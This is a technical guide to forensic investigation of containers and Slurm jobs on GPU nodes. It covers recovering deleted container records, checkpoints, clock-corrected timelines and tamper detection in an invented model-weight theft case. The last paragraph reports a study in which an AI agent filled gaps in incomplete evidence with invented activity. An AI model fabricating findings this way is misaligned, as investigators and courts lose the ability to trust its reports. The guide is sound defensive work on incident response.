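If someone deletes `/var/log/dpkg.log` inside a container, the image still holds the original, and a whiteout in the container's writable layer marks the deletion. `find <writable layer> -type c -ls` lists most whiteouts. A file that the container created and later deleted leaves no whiteout, but its old text is in the host's unallocated space.

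Some of these entries are easy to misread:

- A copied file keeps its old modification time. The birth time of the copy is closer to when someone changed it.
- The kernel makes the copy as soon as a program opens a file for writing, even if the program writes nothing. The investigator should compare the copy with the original before calling it altered.
- With the overlayfs option `metacopy`, changing only a file's permissions copies its metadata but not its content. The content is still in the image layer, so the investigator should read the file through a merged, read-only mount.
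- Since Linux 5.8, many whiteouts can share one inode. Its times then don't show when someone deleted a particular file.

### Where each runtime keeps its records

| Record | containerd | CRI-O | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main directory | `/var/lib/containerd` | `/var/lib/containers/storage` | `/var/lib/docker` |
| List of containers | `io.containerd.metadata.v1.bolt/meta.db` | `overlay-containers/containers.json` or `volatile-containers.json` | One directory each in `containers` |
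| Configuration | In `meta.db` | `config.json` in the container's directory | `config.v2.json` and `hostconfig.json` |
| Times and exit code | `io.containerd.grpc.v1.cri/containers/<id>/status` | `state.json` in the container's directory | `config.v2.json` |
| Captured output | `/var/log/pods` | `/var/log/pods` | `containers/<id>/<id>-json.log` |
| Writable layer | `io.containerd.snapshotter.v1.overlayfs/snapshots/<number>/fs` | `overlay/<layer>/diff` | `overlay2/<layer>/diff` |

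New installations of Docker 29 and later keep their layers in containerd's directory instead, so a tool that looks only in `overlay2` may find none.

According to its documentation, containerd keeps process IDs and other state that must not outlast a reboot in `/run/containerd`, separate from its main directory. The investigator should copy `/run/containerd` before cutting the power.

**The configuration** normally contains the image name, the command and its arguments, the environment variables and the mounts. In a theft of model weights, the mounts matter most because they show whether the container could read the model's directory. The environment variables may include the destination or password used by a transfer program.

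The `meta.db` schema published on pkg.go.dev, a Go documentation site, includes a creation time and an update time for each container. According to comments in Google's copy of the containerd source, a container's labels, image name and specification can change after creation. If the two times differ, the record may not show the original values.

The times in containerd's `status` file are in nanoseconds since 1970. A container that started at 02:36:20 UTC on March 11, 2026 has a `StartedAt` value beginning with 1773196580. `ExitCode` is 0 if the main program finished normally. A value of 137 usually means something killed it with SIGKILL, for example because it ran out of memory.

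**Captured output** is whatever the container's main program prints. Many server images send their logs there instead of to a file, so an intruder who empties `/var/log` inside the container doesn't affect it. On a Kubernetes node, each line looks like this:

`2026-03-11T02:41:07.113482911Z stderr F connection established`

In the CRI log format, `F` marks a complete line and `P` marks part of a longer one. Docker writes the same information in JSON by default, as OSDFIR's *Container Forensics with Docker Explorer* (2021) explains. Kubernetes nodes keep container output under `/var/log` on the host, so an intruder with root on the host who deletes that whole directory also deletes the output.

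These records describe the container's main program. If an intruder opens a shell in an existing container with `kubectl exec`, the runtime doesn't create a new container, and the shell's output goes to the intruder's terminal instead of the captured log.

### Which pod had which GPU

kubelet, the Kubernetes agent on the node, keeps its GPU assignments in `/var/lib/kubelet/device-plugins/kubelet_internal_checkpoint`. Despite its name, this small JSON file has nothing to do with models. A shortened entry looks like this:

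`{"PodUID":"7c1e…","ContainerName":"train","ResourceName":"nvidia.com/gpu","DeviceIDs":{"0":["GPU-41d8…"]}}`

The device ID normally matches the one that `nvidia-smi -L` prints. An entry can outlast its pod, because kubelet usually removes it only when it next assigns a device. kubelet also replaces the file instead of editing it, so earlier versions become deleted files. Searching unallocated space for `PodDeviceEntries` may recover assignments from previous days.

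Clusters that use dynamic resource allocation, Kubernetes' newer method of assigning GPUs, have a separate file, `/var/lib/kubelet/dra_manager_state`. A container that only copies files needs no GPU and may appear in neither file. The directory `/var/lib/kubelet/pods` has a subdirectory for every pod still on the node that holds the pod's temporary volumes.

### What disappears when a container is removed

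A stopped container's configuration, exit time, output and writable layer stay on disk until something removes the container. On Kubernetes, a finished job can remain for days, but once someone deletes the pod, kubelet usually removes its containers and its directory in `/var/log/pods` within a minute or two. Docker removes a container started with `--rm` as soon as it exits.

containerd then deletes the writable layer through *garbage collection*. According to containerd's *Garbage Collection*, a deletion ensures that the next scheduled run takes place, and the default delay before a triggered run is zero. The collector also runs 100 milliseconds after the daemon starts. Restarting containerd "to see if it helps", or booting the node from its own drive, can therefore delete layers that were waiting for removal.

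The investigator can prevent this on a live node by stopping kubelet and then containerd. With containerd's recommended service settings, stopping the daemon leaves the containers running. A container that prints a lot may stall while the daemon is stopped, because containerd normally writes its output to disk. Stopping Docker's daemon, however, also stops its containers unless the `live-restore` setting is on.

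Images usually outlast containers. By default, kubelet starts deleting unused images only when the disk that stores them is 85% full. An image that nobody on the team recognises may therefore be the most visible trace of a deleted pod.

#### Free pages in meta.db

`meta.db` is a Bolt database, a single file divided into pages. When Bolt changes a page, it writes the new version elsewhere in the file and marks the old page as free without erasing it. The configuration of a removed container can therefore stay in `meta.db` until Bolt reuses the page.

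containerd stores that configuration as readable JSON inside a binary wrapper, so a text search works:

`grep -abo '"source":"/weights' copy/meta.db`

Dividing the position of a match by the page size gives the page number. The page size is normally 4,096 bytes, but it is 65,536 on Arm nodes whose kernel uses larger pages. `bbolt pages copy/meta.db` shows which pages are free. Free pages also contain older versions of records that still exist, so the investigator has to check whether the container's ID is in the current list before concluding that someone removed the container.

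How long a free page survives depends on how often the node starts containers. The operator can measure this on a healthy node by removing a test container and repeating the search every few minutes.

The search can also find Docker containers. Synacktiv explains that the `docker` command passes requests to Docker's daemon, which uses containerd to run the container. Docker and CRI-O keep their own records in ordinary files, which they replace with each change, so the investigator looks for old versions in unallocated space.

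### Reconstructing a container that ran for twelve minutes

Suppose someone emptied the text logs at 03:12 on March 11, and `crictl ps -a`, which lists running and stopped containers, shows nothing unusual. The systemd journal is intact. Filtering it for kubelet, containerd and systemd gives these messages, here simplified:

```
02:36:08 kubelet     VerifyControllerAttachedVolume started for volume "data", pod "log-sync"
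02:36:09 containerd  RunPodSandbox Name:log-sync Uid:7c1e… returns sandbox id "a41f…"
02:36:10 containerd  PullImage "rclone/rclone:latest"
02:36:20 containerd  StartContainer for "5be2…" returns successfully
02:48:31 systemd     cri-containerd-5be2….scope: Consumed 9min 40s CPU time
02:49:05 containerd  RemoveContainer for "5be2…" returns successfully
```

A pod called `log-sync` ran a file transfer program for 12 minutes and 11 seconds and was gone half a minute later. The messages don't show which directory it mounted.

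**The layer numbers support this account.** containerd numbers its snapshot directories consecutively and doesn't reuse the numbers. Directory 211 dates from 01:40 and 218 from 03:05. Directories 213 to 216 date from 02:36 and contain the rclone image, while 212 and 217 are missing. This is the expected pattern for one deleted pod, because Kubernetes creates a small helper container (which would be 212), downloads the image, then creates the main container (217). Every removed container leaves a gap, so a gap alone would be weak evidence.

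**The configuration is in a free page.** The search of `meta.db` finds a record containing the ID `5be2…`, the arguments `rclone copy -v /data` with a remote destination, and this mount:

`{"destination":"/data","type":"bind","source":"/weights","options":["rbind","rprivate","ro"]}`

The container could read the host's `/weights` directory but couldn't change it.

**The output is in unallocated space.** kubelet deleted the log file with the pod. The investigator searches the free blocks for the form of its lines:

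`grep -aE '2026-03-11T02:(3[6-9]|4[0-8]):[0-9.:]+Z std(out|err) [FP] ' free.bin`

One line, from 02:48:30, contains `Transferred: 745.058 GiB / 745.058 GiB, 100%`. That is 800 GB, the size of the model. A transfer of that size takes eleven minutes over a 10-gigabit connection, and the container ran slightly longer than that.

The carved line is the weakest part of this evidence because it doesn't contain the container's ID. If the file-system journal still has the log's inode and directory entry, the path can supply the pod's unique ID. Otherwise, the time, size and wording connect the line to this container. The investigator should also check that no other transfer was running at the time. None of these records shows who created the pod, so identifying the creator requires the request log on the Kubernetes control server.

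Nearly all of this work would have been unnecessary if `log-sync` had finished without anyone deleting the pod. Because the way a container ends greatly affects what it leaves behind, *A Forensic Study of Artifact Persistence in Containerd-Based Kubernetes Workloads* (Alharbi, 2026) tested seven termination methods. Each test included two memory images and a text search of the disk. An operator can repeat these tests on a healthy node to learn what traces containers leave under that cluster's settings.

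### Tools for a copied disk

`crictl` and `docker` need a running daemon. For a disk image, the investigator needs a program that reads the runtime's files directly.

OSDFIR's *Investigating a GKE Container* (2022) demonstrates Google's container-explorer on one node of a three-node cluster, after an alert about scans of a web server. The captured output showed requests from sqlmap, a program that tests websites for database flaws, but the cluster's default settings hid the client's address. The investigators copied the node's disk and mounted it read-only. The tool took the creation time, labels and configuration from containerd's database, and merged 19 layers into one read-only view of the container, which other forensic programs could examine as an ordinary directory.

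The container list showed a process ID of 0 and the status "UNKNOWN", which is normal because the disk image doesn't contain the running state. The list identified containers by ID, so the investigators had to get the ID of the `wordpress` container from the live cluster. On an isolated node, the labels in the database can supply the name instead. The article demonstrates a method on a container that still existed, so it provides no evidence about removed ones.

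For Docker, docker-explorer does similar work. CERT's *docker-forensics-toolkit* also prints an image's build history and the latest output. These tools can fail on a particular system. An analyst at Compass Security used docker-explorer to list stopped containers, but its mount command stopped with an error. The analyst can then mount the layers by hand. With only `lowerdir=` in the options, overlayfs has nowhere to write:

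`mount -t overlay overlay -o ro,lowerdir=217/fs:216/fs:215/fs:214/fs:213/fs /mnt/container`

The writable layer comes first and the bottom image layer last. The snapshotter's own database, `metadata.db`, gives the correct order, which isn't always numerical.

### Saving a running container

If the suspicious container is still running, Kubernetes can save its processes to a file. It calls this a checkpoint, but it is unrelated to the checkpoints of a model. Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design document, describes the feature as a way to copy a container for analysis without stopping it or alerting an attacker inside it. The process has four steps:

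1. An administrator on the node sends a request to kubelet, for example `curl -X POST "https://localhost:10250/checkpoint/default/log-sync/sync"` with the necessary certificates.
2. kubelet passes the request to the container runtime, which calls CRIU, a program for saving and restoring Linux processes.
3. CRIU freezes the processes, briefly inserts a small piece of code into each to read its state, and saves the memory, open files and network connections. The processes then continue.
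4. The runtime adds the changed files from the writable layer and packs everything into a `.tar` file in `/var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints`.

Kubernetes (2022) introduced container checkpointing as an alpha feature. According to Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API*, it has been in beta since version 1.30 and is on by default. The container runtime must also support it, as CRI-O and recent versions of containerd do.

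Kubernetes (2023) published a small test in which a container created a file and kept a secret string only in memory. The container's checkpoint archive contained the file, and a text search of the archive's memory pages found the string. The program checkpointctl prints the process tree, connections and other contents of such an archive.

Checkpointing a container through kubelet writes the container's entire memory to disk, normally to the system drive, where it may overwrite deleted logs. The request also fails if the Kubernetes control server is unreachable, as it normally is once the node under investigation has been isolated. `crictl checkpoint --export=<file> <container ID>` avoids kubelet and sends the request directly to the container runtime. A full memory capture of the node already includes the container's memory, so a checkpoint is most useful when that capture is impossible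 or when the investigator wants to restore the processes in a closed test environment.

The investigator should also look for existing checkpoint archives. An archive that nobody on the team can explain is suspicious, because a checkpoint of a server that runs a model can contain the model's weights.

#### Containers that use GPUs

KEP-2008 warns that checkpointing can fail for any container with a GPU or an InfiniBand network adapter. CRIU 4.0, released in 2024, added a plugin for NVIDIA GPUs that first copies the GPU's memory into ordinary memory, so KEP-2008 is out of date in saying that only AMD's GPUs have the necessary CRIU plugin.

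The method will still probably fail on a large training job, because the job's processes usually communicate over InfiniBand or a similar network. Writing out the GPU memory of a DGX H100 at 2 GB/s also takes over five minutes, and the default time limit is two. A container that only copies weights usually has neither a GPU nor direct access to InfiniBand, so the method is more likely to work on the thief's container than on the training job.

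In August 2026, Kubernetes (2026) added alpha support for checkpointing whole pods. The checkpoint archives are in `/var/lib/kubelet/pod-checkpoints`. Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) excludes pods that use GPUs and other devices for now. The feature also wouldn't work on an isolated node, because requests go through the control server.

#### Repeated snapshots

A single container checkpoint misses any process that has already ended. *Forensic Analysis of Container Snapshot Chains for Post-Event Reconstruction* (Stoyanov, Goldoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this, which is to take a checkpoint every few seconds and save only the memory pages that changed. In one test, a scheduled task ran a short Python program that read session tokens from a web server's memory and sent them out. The program wrote no files and didn't appear in any container log. A chain of 19 snapshots over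 43 seconds captured the decoded program, its connection and the data it sent.

They describe the overhead as minimal, but their own figures for the web server NGINX don't support that:

| Per snapshot of NGINX | Full | Changed pages only |
|---|---|---|
| Time the processes were frozen | 1.27 s | 1.19 s |
| Storage | 217 MB | 15 MB |

Saving only changed pages reduced storage by 93% but freezing time by only 6%. At the test's 2.4-second intervals, a server frozen for 1.19 seconds per snapshot would be stopped about half the time. That may be acceptable for a few minutes after an alert, but not for permanent monitoring. Taking a snapshot of NGINX every three seconds would also require 18 GB of storage an hour.

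Stoyanov and colleagues tested their snapshot method only on small workloads and note that containers running training jobs would take more resources to snapshot. Each snapshot includes a hash of the one before it, which exposes later changes. As with sealed systemd journal files, this doesn't protect against an intruder who already has root on the host. The method also can't recover a container that ended before the first snapshot.

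### Containers on Slurm clusters

Slurm clusters often use container tools with no permanent daemon or central database. Enroot, NVIDIA's tool, unpacks an image into an ordinary directory owned by the user. Pyxis, a Slurm plugin, lets users run jobs in Enroot containers with options like `--container-image` and `--container-mounts`. Apptainer, formerly called Singularity, normally runs a single read-only image file.

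| Tool | What may remain after the job | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Enroot with Pyxis | Downloaded layers in `~/.cache/enroot`; containers that the user named, in Enroot's data directory | Exit times, captured output, whiteouts |
| Apptainer | Image files; downloaded images in `~/.apptainer/cache`; logs of background containers in `~/.apptainer/instances` | A record of ordinary runs |

Administrators often move Enroot and Apptainer directories to a scratch drive, so the investigator should read `/etc/enroot/enroot.conf` and look for `APPTAINER_CACHEDIR` in users' settings. Pyxis deletes unnamed containers when the job step ends. An unpacked Enroot directory mixes the image's files with later changes, so identifying deleted files requires comparing the directory with the original image.

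By default, Apptainer gives containers direct access to the user's home directory and `/tmp`. Files a container writes there are ordinary files on the host and outlast the container. Apptainer stores the logs of background containers in a subdirectory named after the host, which helps identify the node that ran a container if all nodes share the home directories.

The better records come from slurmd, Slurm's daemon on the node. At the usual level of detail, its log has a line for each job step:

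`launch task StepId=4711.0 request from UID:1000 GID:1000 HOST:10.0.0.5 PORT:41234`

This gives the job number, the user ID and the machine that sent the request, but not the command or the mounts. If the log was in `/var/log` and someone deleted it, its lines are easy to carve by searching for `StepId=`.

slurmd also keeps working files in its spool directory, often `/var/spool/slurmd`. While a batch job runs, `job04711/slurm_script` there contains the complete script. slurmd deletes it when the job ends, so the investigator should copy it from a live node before the job finishes. Afterwards, searching unallocated space for `#SBATCH` or `--container-mounts=/weights` may recover the script.

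For a running process, the environment variable `SLURM_JOB_ID` in `/proc/<pid>/environ` gives the job number, and `/proc/<pid>/mountinfo` lists the container's mounts. The process's control group also includes the job number, which is harder for an ordinary user to falsify there than in the environment.

If none of these files survive, the job number can still lead to the command. Since version 21.08, Slurm's central accounting database has stored the command line of each submission, including any container options:

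`sacct -j 4711 -o JobID,User,Start,End,NodeList,SubmitLine`

A mount requested inside the batch script may appear only in the line for that job step. The script itself is stored centrally only if the administrator turned on `job_script` in the accounting settings.

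## Combining partial records into one account

A login session, a deleted inode and a Slurm job number may all be traces of the same theft, but they come from sources that use different time formats and sometimes different clocks. Investigators combine them into a *timeline*, a single list of records sorted by time. In *SoK*, Breitinger, Studiawan and Hargreaves (2025) cite a survey in which 80.3% of practitioners used timelines often or almost always.

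Breitinger and colleagues distinguish the *entries* in a timeline from the *events* an investigator infers from them. An entry has a time, a source and a context, which explains what the time refers to. For example, an entry might give a scratch file's modification time as 02:37:55. An investigator might infer that someone finished packing the checkpoint at that time, but a different event could have left the same entry.

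### Building the timeline

1. Convert every time to UTC, and keep the original value next to it.
2. Correct for the error of the clock that produced it.
3. Where the wall clock is doubtful, use the boot ID and monotonic time instead.
4. Merge the entries and sort them.
5. Mark each entry as *original* (from an intact file in its usual place), *recovered* (from a deleted inode, unallocated space, memory or the file-system journal) or *inferred* (worked out from other entries).

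When daylight saving time ends, one hour of local time occurs twice. If a text log doesn't include the time zone, only the order of its lines shows which of the two hours a line belongs to.

Clock errors can be large. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026) cites a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, of which only about 74% were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. If a node's clock drifted steadily after it last synchronised, the investigator can calculate its error at any point since then. On systems that use systemd-timesyncd, the modification time of `/run/systemd/timesync/synchronized` is the time of the last successful synchronisation. That file is in memory, so the investigator has to save its timestamps before cutting the power.

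Investigators can check a node's clock for older periods with *time anchors*, records that contain both a local time and one from an outside source. On Ubuntu, for example, the package lists in `/var/lib/apt/lists` include the date the distributor issued them. If a list's birth time on the node is earlier than that date, the node's clock was slow.

Monotonic time can date an entry written while the wall clock was wrong. Suppose a systemd journal entry has an impossible date and a monotonic time of 812 seconds. Another entry with the same boot ID, written after the clock was corrected, has a monotonic time of 1,412 seconds and a wall-clock time of 02:20:00. The first entry is 600 seconds older, so it was written at 02:10:00.

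Sorting records by time can suggest an order that the evidence doesn't support. Heinzl and Nissl explain that, if clock error is the only guide, the order of two events is certain only if their times differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' possible errors. If the node's corrected time may be wrong by 2 seconds and the storage server's by 1 second, events less than 3 seconds apart could have happened in either order. Within one source, sequence numbers or audit serial numbers settle the order. But some audit systems condense repeated records to save space. *Ellipsis* (2022) describes one that discards exact times and serial numbers, so the fine order of events in different processes is lost.

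### What Plaso and Dissect can read

Plaso extracts times from a disk image and merges them. Debian's *Parsers-and-plugins.md* (2020) lists parsers for syslog files, the systemd journal and `audit.log`, the last under the name `selinux`. Plaso's *Python Module Index* also includes bash history, Docker, package installations and file times, and Forensics Wiki lists the `utmp` format. Two commands produce a timeline:

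```
log2timeline --storage-file gpu17.plaso --parsers linux system.img
psort -w gpu17.csv gpu17.plaso
```

Portland State University's *Plaso* recommends running only the relevant parsers, because running all of them is slow. Parser names have changed between versions, so a command copied from a guide may fail. `log2timeline --info` prints the names the installed version accepts.

Dissect is a set of Python libraries and commands that answers narrower questions faster. Politehnica Bucharest demonstrates version 3.22, which reads disk images without mounting them, parses logs and command history, and exports the results as JSON or CSV or to the search platforms Splunk and Elastic. A typical query is:

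`target-query -f journal,audit,wtmp,commandhistory system.img`

According to Dissect's *Plugins*, each kind of artefact has its own plugin, and `target-query --list` prints those available.

Neither program corrects for a wrong clock, so the investigator has to do that after the export. The investigator also has to add carved log lines, old inodes from the file-system journal and free pages of a container database separately. Traditional syslog lines have no year. A program normally infers it from the file's timestamps, which a carved fragment lacks. A given version may also not support newer formats such as `wtmp.db`. The investigator should confirm that each source contributed at least one known entry, because a program may skip an unsupported file without reporting an error.

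### A worked case

In this invented case, an operator notices on the morning of May 14, 2026, that the node gpu-17 has no text logs from before 03:05. It runs Ubuntu 24.04 with auditd. One audit rule covers reads of `/weights`, a directory on network storage, but no rule covers program starts or connections. The nodes share users' home directories, but root's is on the system drive.

At 09:00 UTC the node's clock is 19.5 seconds fast. It last synchronised 78 hours earlier, so it gained 0.25 seconds an hour. At 03:00, after 72 hours, it was 18 seconds fast. An audit record with the time 1778725468, which is 02:24:28 on the node's clock, therefore belongs at 02:24:10. The investigator allows for a remaining error of 2 seconds.

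| UTC | Trace and source | Mark | What it shows alone | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:17:04 | SSH login as maria, systemd journal | Original | Someone used maria's key | Audit session 212 |
| 02:24:10 | `tar` starts opening 96 files in `/weights/run7`, audit records | Original | Root in session 212 opened these files | Connects the files to the login |
| 02:37:55 | Last change to a 412 GB scratch file, old inode in the file-system journal | Recovered | A large file existed | Its size fits an archive of the 96 files |
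| 02:39:28 | Root's `known_hosts` changes | Original | Root's SSH client probably contacted a new host | A possible destination |
| 02:39:41 | Access time of the scratch file, same old inode | Recovered | A program read the file | Fits the start of a transfer |
| 02:58:10 | ext4 frees the scratch file, deleted inode | Recovered | Someone removed a file | The latest possible end of a transfer |
| 03:01:40 | `sudo rm /var/log/syslog.1`, dana's shell history | Original | Dana entered a command to delete a log | Misleading, as explained below |
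| 03:05:00 | ext4 frees nine rotated logs in one second, deleted inodes | Recovered | The logs disappeared together | Session 212 was still open |

The systemd journal also shows that maria's session became root through sudo at 02:19 and ended at 03:06.

The scratch file's size helps test whether it was a `tar` archive of the 96 files. `tar` adds a short header to each file and pads the file to a multiple of 512 bytes, so the archive should be roughly 80 kilobytes larger than the files' combined size. The size recorded in the old inode matches this estimate.

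#### The trace that misleads

The command in dana's history could have come from any node, because the history file is on shared storage. The line is therefore not conclusive, even though dana is an administrator, the command deletes a log, and its time is just before the logs disappeared.

The investigator finds no session for dana on gpu-17 that night in the systemd journal, the audit records or the login databases. The systemd journal on gpu-22 contains sudo's message for the same command at 03:01:40, when dana was making room on a full drive. The times also don't match, because ext4 on gpu-17 freed `syslog.1` 200 seconds after dana's command, and the combined error of the two clocks is at most about 3 seconds.

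### Grading each conclusion separately

In *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*, Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger (2024) recommend the C-Scale, a method for grading digital evidence that takes into account how many independent sources agree and how hard each one is to alter. Under these two criteria, each conclusion in the invented case gets a different grade.

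The evidence that someone cleared the logs is very strong. Nine log files with rotation dates spanning four weeks lost their inodes in the same second, while the systemd journal continued without a reboot. Log rotation on this node runs at midnight and removes only the oldest copies.

The 03:05:00 timestamp is strong evidence to within a few seconds, because it comes from ext4 and the monotonic times in the systemd journal show that the clock didn't jump that night. The deletion time of the current `auth.log` would be less reliable, because rsyslog may have kept the file open.

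The investigator can be less certain that maria's session deleted the logs, because the audit system recorded no deletion and the argument relies on elimination. Session 212 was the only login session with root access at 03:05, and no scheduled task or cluster management job ran then. A hidden process that the intruder had started earlier could still have deleted the logs. The evidence identifies maria's account and key but does not show who was using them.

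The evidence is strong that root opened all 96 files in session 212, and fairly strong that `tar` read them completely. The audit records prove only that the files were opened. The archive's matching size supports the complete read, although its content is gone. Recording every read call would not have made the analysis much simpler. As *GrAALF* (2019) notes, Linux audit records often identify an open file only by number, so an analyst has to find the earlier record that connects this number to a name.

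The evidence that the weights left the machine is weak. The disk shows an archive, a contact with an outside host and a first read of the archive 13 seconds later. A backup to an approved server or a transfer that failed after one megabyte would leave the same traces.

#### Why the disk rarely proves a transfer

Sending a file over the network doesn't change it, except possibly its access time. The transfer program may write a log, as in the earlier rclone container example, but `scp` and `ssh` normally keep no record of how much they sent.

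The disk can still show how much of the archive could have been sent. ext4 freed the archive only when no process had it open, so any transfer of that file had to fit in the 1,109 seconds between 02:39:41 and 02:58:10. At 10 gigabits per second, sending all 412 GB takes about five and a half minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, only 139 GB, about a third of the archive, could have been sent in the full 1,109 seconds. These limits don't apply if a second program read `/weights` directly and sent the data without making a copy.

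Even a record that one process read the checkpoint and later sent data doesn't prove that it sent the checkpoint. Jeyaraman and Atallah (2006), in *An empirical study of automatic event reconstruction systems*, measured how often this kind of inference goes wrong. They ran ten Linux programs and recorded about 111,000 system calls. One method they tested, from a system called BackTracker, treats everything a process has read as a cause of everything it does afterwards. They compared the results with a trace of how data actually moved through each program:

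| Program | False links |
|---|---|
| `wget` | 32% |
| `cp` | 67% |
| `tar` | 93% |
| `gpg` | 96% |

The method missed none of the real links, so it is good for finding candidates, but it is a poor way to prove what a process sent. The programs are old versions, and none is a multi-threaded server, so the percentages may not apply to a current transfer tool.

In the invented case, the missing evidence is probably on the network. If the firewall recorded about 412 GB from gpu-17 to the suspected host between 02:39 and 02:58, the grade rises from weak to strong. If it recorded 3 MB, this archive almost certainly didn't leave by that route.

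### How independent the sources are

Two files that record the same event may share one source. For example, the SSH login entries in the systemd journal and `auth.log` come from the same sshd message, so both may be false if an intruder has replaced sshd. Investigators should therefore count independent sources rather than files.

The traces in the invented case come mainly from messages logged by programs like sshd, the kernel's audit records, and ext4 timestamps. These aren't fully independent, because they share one kernel and one clock. The firewall's log is more independent because root on gpu-17 can't change it.

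An intruder with root can alter every record on the node, but keeping the records consistent with each other is much harder. To remove the login at 02:17, they would have to renumber the systemd journal and the audit records separately, make `wtmp` and `lastlog` match them, and erase older versions from the file-system journal, free space and memory.

Each change also creates new evidence in the file system. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) distinguishes *first-order traces*, which are contradictions within the altered data, from *second-order traces*, which are evidence of the tampering itself, such as signs that someone ran a particular tool. In the study, ten students had two weeks to reverse the apparent order of two events on a running Windows 10 machine. They considered both kinds of trace but tended to concentrate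 on the records that were easiest to change. The group was small and the operating system was different, so this is only weak evidence of what an intruder on a Linux server would do.

Vanini and colleagues list seven factors that affect how well a source resists tampering, including permissions, file format and whether the machine has software that can edit it. They designed their simple scoring for ordinary cases, not for highly skilled attackers. Permissions offer little protection against someone with root, but formats and counters still affect how hard tampering is. Heinzl and Nissl also warn that a forged series of times can be internally consistent. Agreement between sources makes forgery less likely but can't rule it out.

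Vanini and colleagues describe a real case in which comparing database versions exposed alterations. In the dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, examiners checked MySQL databases on an Ubuntu server. They recovered older copies by carving, compared them row by row with the current ones, looked for records out of sequence, and compared database and file system timestamps to find backdating.

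### False alarms and missed tampering

An investigator can mistake an ordinary fault for tampering. Comparing several sources usually reveals the difference:

| Cause | Text logs | systemd journal | File system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | Stop abruptly, then resume | New boot ID, often a `.journal~` file | Replays its journal at the next mount |
| Rotation | Only the oldest copies are missing | Continues normally | Frees old logs at the scheduled time |
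| Reinstallation | All start at the same time | Starts then too, often with a new machine ID | Has a recent creation date |
| Deliberate deletion | Several are missing or start late | Continues, unless someone deleted it too | Frees several logs together, off schedule |

`dumpe2fs -h` prints the creation date of an ext4 volume. For gpu-17, that date is in 2025, which rules out a recent reinstallation of that volume.

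It is sometimes unclear whether configuration, tampering or the passage of time explains missing data. Breitinger and colleagues identify a lack of research on how to tell these causes apart and on how long traces last. The best available substitute is to repeat the suspected action on a healthy node. *Efficient Fingerprint Matching for Forensic Event Reconstruction* (Latzo, 2021) describes an automatic method based on this idea. Latzo recorded the logs and system calls that known actions produced on a Linux server with SSH and Docker, then searched other logs for the same patterns.

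The opposite mistake is to treat a consistent record as a complete one. The audit records on gpu-17 are consistent with each other, but no audit rule covered network connections, so the records would look the same if the intruder had also connected to ten other hosts.

Investigators can test whether a node's records are complete by checking them for events known from elsewhere, such as jobs in Slurm's central database or administrators' logins through a gateway. If any of these events is missing, the records are incomplete. If 30 randomly chosen events are all present, random losses are probably below about 10%, by the rule of three (3 divided by the number of events checked). This test doesn't detect an intruder who removed only their own traces.

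#### How often analysts get it wrong

Several experiments have tested whether analysts can recognise forged evidence. Schneider, Wolf and Freiling (2020), in *Tampering with digital evidence is hard*, had students plant a false SSH connection in memory images of a Linux machine. Other students and teams of professionals then judged which images were forged. Schneider, Düsel and colleagues (2022), in *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments*, compare those results with tests on disk images of Ubuntu machines:

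| Forgery | Analysts | Forgeries missed | Untouched images called forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visit added | Students | 0 of 6 | 1 of 5 |
| SSH connection added | Students | 2 of 10 | 0 of 12 |
| SSH connection added | Professional teams | 16 of 91 | 8 of 92 |
| Website visit removed, first test | Students | 11 of 31 | 0 of 12 |
| Website visit removed, second test | Students | 2 of 21 | 3 of 21 |
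| Website visit removed | Professional teams | 20 of 54 | 17 of 47 |

The professionals probably did worse than in their normal work, because they were taking part in timed competitions and some teams guessed. The forgers could edit a copied image at leisure, which an intruder on a running node can't do. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of error rates in a real investigation, but they show that both kinds of error occur.

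False alarms matter especially when an operator checks a whole cluster. About half the images in the last test were forged. If an intruder had instead altered only 50 of 1,000 nodes, analysts with the error rates in the last row would find about 31 of them and wrongly flag about 344 others, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. A second, independent source should confirm each alarm before anyone acts on it.

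AI tools can make similar errors when they build the timeline. In a test described in *AI Agents vs. Human Investigators* (2026), an AI agent filled gaps in incomplete memory images from an Android phone with invented activity, while a human investigator marked them as gaps. *Evaluating the Reliability of Digital Forensic Evidence Discovered by Large Language Model* (2026) reports 95.24% precision and 100% recall, but from only one case study. Twenty correct findings and one false one would produce the same percentages. Whichever tool builds the timeline, each entry should include the file and byte position it came from, so that a reviewer can look up the original and reject any entry that has none.
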